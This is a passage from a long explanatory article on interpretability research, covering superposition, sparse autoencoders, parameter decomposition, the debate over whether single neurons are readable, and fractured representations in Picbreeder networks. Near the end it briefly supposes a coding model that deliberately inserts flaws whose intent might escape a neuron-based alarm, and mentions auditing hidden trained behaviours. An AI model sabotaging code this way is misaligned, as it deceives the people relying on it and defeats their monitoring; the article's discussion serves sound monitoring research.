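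To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored point by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products. If only the first feature is active, the stored point is (1, 0). The first feature then reads 1, and the second reads 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5. With the offset b at zero, the possible cases are:

| Active features | Readings | After the cut-off at zero | Squared error |
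|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The triangle is perfect for one feature at a time and poor for combinations. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. The average error is then

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Its best fixed guess for the missing feature is p, which leaves an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, dropping one gives an error of 0.0099, about 65 times the triangle's 0.00015. If each is active half the time, the triangle has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

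Rarity matters because a missing feature causes an error every time it should appear, whereas interference causes one only when two features appear together. The cut-off at zero also matters because, without it, the readings of −0.5 would themselves be errors, and the triangle would do worse than dropping a feature even at 1 per cent. Elhage and colleagues found that networks without a cut-off never used superposition.

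In Elhage and colleagues' larger experiments, five rare features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, features often formed pairs pointing in opposite directions along a shared dimension, and the arrangement changed abruptly as the features became rarer. The researchers suspected that some of this neat geometry was specific to their toy model. The general argument that networks can store more concepts than they have neurons is more robust, because wide layers have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere only slightly.

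On this theory, a network's true parts are its features, which behave like the neurons of an imaginary, much larger network where each neuron has one meaning and few are active at once. However, the toy data was built from rare, independent features. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but they don't establish how much real models use it.

### Learning a dictionary of features

If features are rare and add up, a program might recover them from a network's activity without being told what they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. In the version described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), it takes the activity x of one layer and computes

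f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ), and then x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary and is usually much longer than x. Column i of W_d, written dᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions weighted by their strengths, plus a fixed offset. Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise avoid it by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Training starts from random directions and typically runs for about 200,000 steps of a few thousand tokens each. For the triangle, a dictionary containing the three correct directions describes the point (1, 0) by f = (1, 0, 0), with no error and a penalty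 of λ.

In 2024, Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The researchers found features for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium and function calls in computer code. Another responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the dictionary had learned only from text. When they strengthened this feature, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge, so later layers must respond to that direction.

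The feature's name is still misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, but weaker activations are far more common.

### Where the dictionaries fail

A dictionary always leaves some activity unexplained, and a stricter sparsity penalty leaves more. Anthropic reported these results for the residual stream of a small four-layer model, with 131,072 features:

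| λ | Average number of active features | Activity left unexplained | Predictive performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 10% | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 16% | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 25% | 84% |

A recovery of 96 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale starts from a model with that activity removed altogether, which predicts very badly. A stricter test is to compare the loss in performance with earlier stages of the model's training. OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the activity at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training, according to figures cited in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026).

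The sparsity penalty also helps explain why broad features split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Suppose two features at right angles, each with strength 1, often occur together. The penalty is 2λ if the dictionary lists them separately, but only about 1.41λ if it uses a single entry for their combination, which has length √2. A dictionary with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by adding the combination, even if the network has no separate part for it.

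David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem in 2024, which they called absorption. A dictionary may contain one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". Because "short" always begins with "s", training can reduce the penalty by building the first feature's direction into the second and leaving the first inactive on that word. The "s" feature then works on most words but fails on "short", and anyone using it as an alarm would not be warned of the failure.

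Two dictionaries can also differ only because they began from different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose reported the 30 per cent overlap for dictionaries with about 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B. Researchers have even extracted plausible-looking features from untrained networks.

The SAE method assumes that a network's true parts are directions that are rarely active and each mean something on their own. If this were fully correct, large enough dictionaries should converge on one list of features. Instead, features split and dictionaries differ, which could be due to imperfect training or to parts that have a different structure.

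### Are features directions?

The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A famous early example is arithmetic with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This arithmetic was less general than it seemed, as one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one.

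The survey distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, is false. Some recurrent networks, for instance, encode a token's position in a sequence by the magnitude at which they store the token, rather than by a direction. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, is true but almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

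A negative result may also mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for black and white pieces was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but one that distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The network had represented the board linearly, but in terms the researchers hadn't tried at first.

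Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim. Researchers should also state whether a linear probe can read the feature or whether the model uses it. This would make individual claims testable, though it wouldn't end the argument over what counts as linear.

The days of the week show why. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and the survey lists this as a counterexample to the strong version. But if you score each day along its own direction from the centre, the right day always scores highest, so the circle would pass the survey's own test for a linear representation. Both descriptions are accurate, because a linear probe can tell the seven days apart but no single direction in the plane represents "how late in the week it is".

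### Curves and surfaces

The shape matters when someone tries to change a representation. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from an interpretability company, describes this problem in a simple network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car driving between two hills. The network represents the car's position as points along a curve. When the researchers moved the network's activity along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the landscape. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to another place whose representation lay on that line. This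 is good evidence that the network uses the curve, but the example is a toy with one obvious variable.

Curves also appear in large language models. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a task that requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The model represents these counts in order along a smooth curve that bends through several dimensions. The bending lets a single neuron respond only to one range of counts, such as those near 40. If the counts lay on a straight line, a neuron could detect "more than 40 characters" but not "about 40", because its input would keep rising or falling with the count.

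A dictionary of directions can describe a curve only by covering it with many short pieces. Goodfire found a curve on which a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end, through "car", to "wire" at the other. An SAE described the same curve with 23 features. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles, so a reader would be unlikely to guess from them that the curve was about rhyme.

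This may partly explain why dictionaries split and disagree. A curve has no natural number of pieces, so a larger dictionary can always cut it more finely, and two dictionaries can cut it in different places. Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement arises this way.

Researchers who study this geometry think the true parts are whole shapes, each representing one variable, such as a circle for days or a line for character counts. Their examples are mostly variables already known to be cyclic or ordered. The shape to expect for sarcasm or an error in code is less clear, and a direction may describe these well enough.

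### Taking apart the weights instead

Both approaches describe the information in a network, but a circuit also needs the weights that process it. Parameter decomposition starts with the weights. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. For an input x, a piece outputs

u × (v · x).

A piece of the matrix might read the direction for "spider" and write the direction for "eight". The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

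The weights alone do not determine the pieces. For example, the matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged is the sum of two pieces, one for each number, but it is also two-thirds of the sum of three pieces, each of which reads and writes one of the directions in the triangle. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed three criteria for choosing between such options: the pieces should add up to the original weights, any one input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, though Apollo Research, where they worked, noted that it took a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less computation.

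Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a third version, VPD, to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers. Training works roughly as follows:

1. Divide each matrix into many pieces, starting with far more than the network is likely to need.
2. Train a second network to predict, for every token, how important each piece is, from 0 to 1.
3. Switch off the unimportant pieces, fully or partly, in many different combinations. Choose some combinations at random and others by searching for the ones that do the most damage.
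4. Adjust the pieces and the predictions so that the output barely changes, while penalising pieces for being important too often.

The combinations in the third step rule out decompositions that only memorize the model's outputs. A decomposition could have one piece for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. This lookup table would pass a test that always switched off all the other pieces together, even though it contains nothing about how the model works. It would fail when some of the other pieces were left on, because they would interfere and make the output wrong.

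The same requirement should discourage splitting, and it seems to. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method anywhere from half to four times the original number of pieces, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000. In a similar test, the number of features in two kinds of transcoder grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The method's stable count is the best evidence so far that a method can find a definite number of parts in a language model.

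Many of the pieces had recognisable functions. Two of them worked together across several attention heads to direct attention to recent tokens, which a study of single heads would have missed. The team also edited a piece involved in emoticons so that the model would complete them with an "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

The decomposition is not very accurate yet. With unimportant pieces switched off, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 27 per cent of its training, depending on how they were switched off. This looks good next to the 10 per cent for GPT-4, where only one layer was replaced, but the models are too different to compare fairly. A search for harmful combinations also succeeds. After 20 steps of searching, the change in the model's predictions measured 0.83 on a scale where 0 is no change, and after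 320 steps it measured 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance may be unrealistic, because an adversary can line up many tiny effects that would normally cancel. This is the earlier problem of a thousand weak weights pushing the same way, and they say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

### How far the method has reached

In a forum summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described its approach, VPD, as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested this claim in *Weights Read and Write Features*, using one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four examples that activated a piece of the matrix and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With VPD's pieces, the model succeeded 20 per cent of the time on Gemma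 and 22 per cent on Qwen.

Their own method did much better, with 62 and 57 per cent. It links each piece of the weights to one feature of an SAE-like dictionary, so that the piece is on only when the feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, because they ran it on a single matrix and it was designed to divide a whole network at once.

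Cao and colleagues have also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights. In larger models, with up to 8 billion weights, they have decomposed only one matrix at a time. They reached that size partly by dropping the requirement that unimportant pieces can be switched off in any combination. That requirement protects VPD from lookup tables and splitting, so the pieces from the larger models may have some of the same faults as SAE features.

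Parameter decomposition treats pieces of a network's weights as its true parts, with each piece needed for only some inputs. It doesn't assume that features are directions, so several pieces could together process a feature represented as a curve. But Bushnaq and colleagues do assume that the network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise there would be no separate pieces to find.

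Even where the method works, the decomposed network is still large. The main VPD decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, each made of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers. Together they contain 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. The decomposition helps because only about 205 pieces matter at any one token, so a person could in principle check a single prediction without understanding the other 9,800.

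## Can single neurons be understood after all?

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both replace a network's neurons with parts learned in a second round of training. Researchers accepted the extra work and errors because most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026, several groups re-examined individual neurons and reported that many can be interpreted directly.

### Circuits built from neurons

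In earlier comparisons, circuits made of SAE features needed far fewer parts than circuits made of what researchers called neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these comparisons had used the wrong values for the neurons. A transformer layer multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed list of weights, sums the resulting lists, and adds this sum to the residual stream. Earlier work had treated the entries of this sum as the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied, each layer has 14,336 neurons but the sum has only 4,096 entries, so each entry mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' own outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

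Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing).

Each term measures how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one, and "nothing" means that the circuit's neurons are also fixed at their averages. If the difference is 6 points in the whole model, 1 with nothing and 5.9 with the circuit, faithfulness is (5.9 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.98. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should make the preference for the right verb disappear.

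Trying every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so the researchers estimated which ones mattered. The usual method changes the model's activity in small steps from one sentence to its counterpart with the other verb form, and measures each neuron's influence at every step. A newer method, RelP, freezes the attention patterns and cut-offs at their values for one sentence. The remaining computation is linear, so one calculation gives every neuron's influence. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP achieved near-perfect scores on both tests, which closed the gap with SAE features. The final tests used the original model, so they did not depend on the estimates being right.

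Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment, in which a model has to work out which state Dallas is in before it can name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried out steps such as identifying the state from the city, and changing their activity changed the answer.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, though, and a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. The same 200 neurons could control the verb's form even if each had five unrelated functions in other sentences.

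### Cats, cars and V shapes

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons do not have unrelated functions. He had helped write *Zoom In*, which made superposition a leading explanation for unreadable neurons. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, thinks he and his colleagues misread their main examples.

The most famous one was the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round things, such as balls and wheels, have the opposite effect. This is good evidence for the V-shape explanation, because we wouldn't expect a neuron that merely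 combined cats with cars to respond to a jet of water. But *Zoom In* also listed cat legs among the things the neuron responds to, and the explanation has to cover those too.

The other example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later layer uses that combination. Leiphone describes the supposed dog neurons as detectors for left-right symmetric objects facing the camera, which can be cars as well as dogs. The training photographs included so many dogs that the images the original tool generated to excite a neuron tended to show dogs, whatever the neuron detected.

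Cammarata says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and he knows of no other published example. Losing these examples weakens the case for superposition in real networks, although the toy models still show that it can happen.

### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to faults in the network's design that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding design improvements that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

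He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and their neurons remained broadly readable. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Leiphone reports a harsher test in which he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader category, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If the network packed unrelated features together when it had too few neurons, all ten should have been unreadable.

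These results suggest that much of the original messiness came from the network's design. They are weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the theory predicts it only for rare features. In the toy model with three features and two dimensions, superposition helps only if each feature is active less than a third of the time. Curves are common in photographs, so a network with too few neurons might merge its curve detectors under either theory. Language models are a harder test because they have to store a huge number of facts that each come up very rarely.

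Older designs also provide some evidence against relying on single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions that capture most of the variation in activity. This fits Cammarata's view that old designs are partly why neurons were hard to understand. But if readable neurons depend on the design, some capable networks may not have them.

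### How a neuron acquires new meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd combinations to what he calls recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron adds meanings related to the ones it already has. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination arbitrary.

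Under superposition, a network can combine features only because they rarely occur together, so we can learn little about either feature from the combination. Under recursive generalisation, each new meaning a neuron takes on should be related to an earlier one. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and says that this pattern held everywhere he looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, which also spread into related meanings.

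But with enough steps, people can connect almost anything. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then also to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. This sequence seems reasonable only to someone who already knows how it ends. A fairer test would show people what a neuron responds to early in training and ask them to pick its later additions from a list of equally common alternatives. If the additions were arbitrary, people would do no better than chance.

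### Counting jobs in a language model

Cammarata's estimates for language models count poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's output. A neuron in most recent models computes two sums from its inputs, puts one of them (the gate) through a smooth cut-off, and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate is 3, the output is about 6 when the other sum is 2 and about −6 when it is −2. The neuron can therefore push the residual stream in either of two opposite directions.

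In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. He counts a neuron with a different job at each pole as two poles with one job each, but a count of whole neurons would treat it as one neuron with two jobs.

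Cammarata had also started the 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 could explain fewer than 2 per cent of GPT-2's neurons. The model, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so the rise to 90 per cent doesn't show how much cleaner models have become. The earlier project required predicting how active a neuron would be on every word, which is harder than naming its main function.

Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single concept. One neuron is most active on text about the *Titanic* and more weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. An automatic tool mistakenly attributed several unrelated functions to the same neuron, when often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

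He examined some samples more closely, looking only at strong activations. In these, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

### Three tests on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, in place of each large block. For each token, a small component called the router chooses a few experts to run. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer.

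The first test measured how many of these activations matter. For every token, the team kept the strongest 320 in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, which raises perplexity by about 6 per cent. The weak activations therefore have little combined effect, although many weak effects could have added up to a large one. An average over ordinary text could still hide larger damage to particular abilities.

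In the second test, the team examined what each neuron does in different contexts by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped occasions with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but found that these have only a few modes.

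In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model judged with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage. The task was fairly easy because the passages used for comparison were random text. For a neuron that responds only to French legal terms, the description "French" would mostly pass, because random passages are rarely in French. Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms for a rare feature. If a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both active and inactive passages, the judge would find nine or ten of the real cases and raise about 500 false alarms.

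The simulation test was more demanding. The team removed a neuron and used its description to predict its activity token by token, concentrating on strong activations. Putting the predicted values back into the model undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.05 and the best possible repair would undo 0.04 of that, a score of 73 per cent would mean undoing about 0.029. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These two results are better evidence than the detection score, because a vague description would probably not produce either.

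### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of a neuron list the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same list of numbers multiplied by the neuron's output. They used the Jacobian lens to translate these lists into words.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two otherwise unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, but an automatic description of what activates it does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap, who did this work at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

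That figure depends on the lens, which works best for concepts that correspond to single words. The lens also produced mostly noise in Claude's early layers, so the result may be less informative about neurons there.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model's store of facts can therefore be messy but still decomposable.

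Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). To detect harmful text, they chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

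Readable neurons are already useful when nobody has labelled examples, for instance because nobody yet knows what to look for. When labels exist, a trained classifier is usually better at detecting a behaviour, although it doesn't explain how the model produces that behaviour.

### Neurons or the residual stream?

The arguments against superposition in neurons do not rule it out elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained transformer close to full capacity. One reason is that the residual stream has much less room. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers write to the same 4,096 dimensions, so most neurons have to share them.

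Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The last reason comes from VPD, the parameter decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a small language model. They found fewer active pieces than neurons, whereas we might expect a network with more features than neurons to need more. This is weak evidence for now, because the decomposed model predicted text much worse than the original.

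If Linsefors is right, the two sides are describing different parts of the network. Researchers could interpret individual neurons directly, but would still need a method such as an SAE to separate the concepts that share the residual stream.

### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) with measurements of 23 models, which had between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, the group found how many neurons it must keep at every token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

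| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Gemma figures are consistent with one another. The share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, and

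36 × 21.5/37.9 ≈ 20.4,

which matches 286,000 divided by 14,000.

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction, as Goodfire's account would suggest, but explaining a whole prediction still means examining more neurons. That number grew more slowly than the models did, since the largest Gemma has 100 times as many weights as the smallest. The test is also stricter for models with lower loss, because an increase of 2.9 per cent is 0.087 nats when the loss is 3 nats but only 0.058 nats when it is 2.

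These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because their circuit only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the whole prediction.

inneratom-ai also questioned the 92.2 per cent figure. Goodfire's test left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that runs on every token. If it has 512 neurons per layer, the model kept 832 of 4,608 neurons, or about 18 per cent, instead of the 7.8 per cent that the original figure implies. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. It is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

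Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a router sends one expert only the names of places. A neuron in that expert might seem to respond only to "Colorado", even though it would also respond to many other words if it received them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the inputs. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

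The router is part of the model, so the neuron's selectivity is real when the model runs normally. But that selectivity depends on both the router and the neuron, so describing the neuron alone would explain it only partly.

### One job or several?

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither Goodfire nor its critics dispute that a minority of neurons can account for most of a prediction, or that some neurons really are polysemantic. The 90 per cent figure is less settled, because it depends on how people count jobs:

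| Neuron | Why someone might count one job | Why someone might count several |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | It adds the same name each time | Password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated |
| "diy" | Each meaning grew out of the one before | "Do it yourself" does not contain "iy" |
| *Titanic* | Its strongest activations concern one ship | Weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines |
| Colorado | One mode is much more common | It also has a rare mode for tornadoes |

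Researchers can test some uses of a neuron without agreeing on how many jobs it has. They need only the name to predict what the John neuron will add, but to use it as an alarm for password cracking, they also need to know about the Gospels, because otherwise Bible study will set it off. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim, which will also need a rule for counting jobs.

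Most of the prominent critics doubted that readable neurons would explain much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives several of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

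Potts's remark was fairer in October than after the November measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is different from understanding what the network does with it. If the share of unreadable neurons in the largest Gemma were 3 per cent, as estimated for Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 of the 286,000 neurons it needs would be unreadable at every token. Even if all of them were readable, the labels would not show how the neurons work together.

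Cammarata acknowledges that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The question is important for an alarm meant to catch a coding model that deliberately inserts flaws. Such a model might have readable neurons for security checks, array lengths and what a reviewer is likely to notice, but these neurons are also active when it writes honest code. The intention to insert a flaw might appear only in how the model combines them.

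## Can two networks with the same output be organised differently inside, and what decides it?

A network can have neurons that are easy to interpret and still be badly organised. Suppose one neuron adds up pencils and another adds up chickens. Each is easy to interpret, but the network has two mechanisms for addition where one would do, and correcting the first would not improve the second. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argued that ordinary training tends to produce this kind of duplication and that good performance can hide it. Their main evidence comes from pairs of networks that output the same image.

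### A network that is a picture

Each of these networks takes in a point's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every point of a grid produces an image. This image shows everything the network does, whereas a picture from an image generator is only one of its many outputs.

The same goes for each neuron. A neuron outputs one number per point, so colouring the points by that number gives a picture of all its behaviour. For example, a neuron that computes

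2e^(−x²) − 1

outputs 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the left and right halves of its picture match. Any later neuron that gets its information about x only from this one will also have a symmetric picture.

The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more favourites. A program then combined or randomly changed the networks that generated them, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection, and showed the next generation. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from, and nobody had to aim at a particular result. In the ancestry of one skull image, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull.

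Kumar and colleagues made the second network by rewriting the skull network in standard layers, without changing what it computes, and then replacing its weights with random ones. They trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at every point of a 256 × 256 grid. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

The pictures of their neurons look very different. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the image match only at the output. Networks that produce images of a butterfly and an apple show the same contrast.

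### Changing one weight

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and watched how the image changed. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In the Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the image and broke its symmetry.

Two programs can draw the same image of a pair of eyes in different ways. One draws an eye wherever x² is close to 0.25. The other draws one eye where x is close to 0.5 and a second where x is close to −0.5. Changing 0.25 to 0.36 in the first program moves both eyes outwards, to 0.6 and −0.6, but changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the second moves only one.

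The published examples show both networks at their best, and the team released the complete set so that others could check. Networks with ordinary neurons that cut off at zero were also disorderly after training, so the unusual neurons in Picbreeder networks, which compute sine waves and bell curves, don't alone explain the disorder. The team also tested whether the trained skull network was orderly along directions that combine several neurons. Plotting the directions of greatest variation made it look only slightly tidier, and changing its weights in random directions still distorted the skull, while the same changes to the Picbreeder network produced recognisable variations.

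### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same work in different contexts. A unified representation has one piece and reuses it. They call a representation entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, and factored if they don't. These are two separate distinctions, as imaginary versions of the skull show:

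| | Factored | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Unified | One weight widens both eyes and nothing else | One weight widens both eyes and also bends the mouth |
| Fractured | Each eye has its own weight, and neither affects anything else | Each eye has its own weight, and both also bend the mouth |

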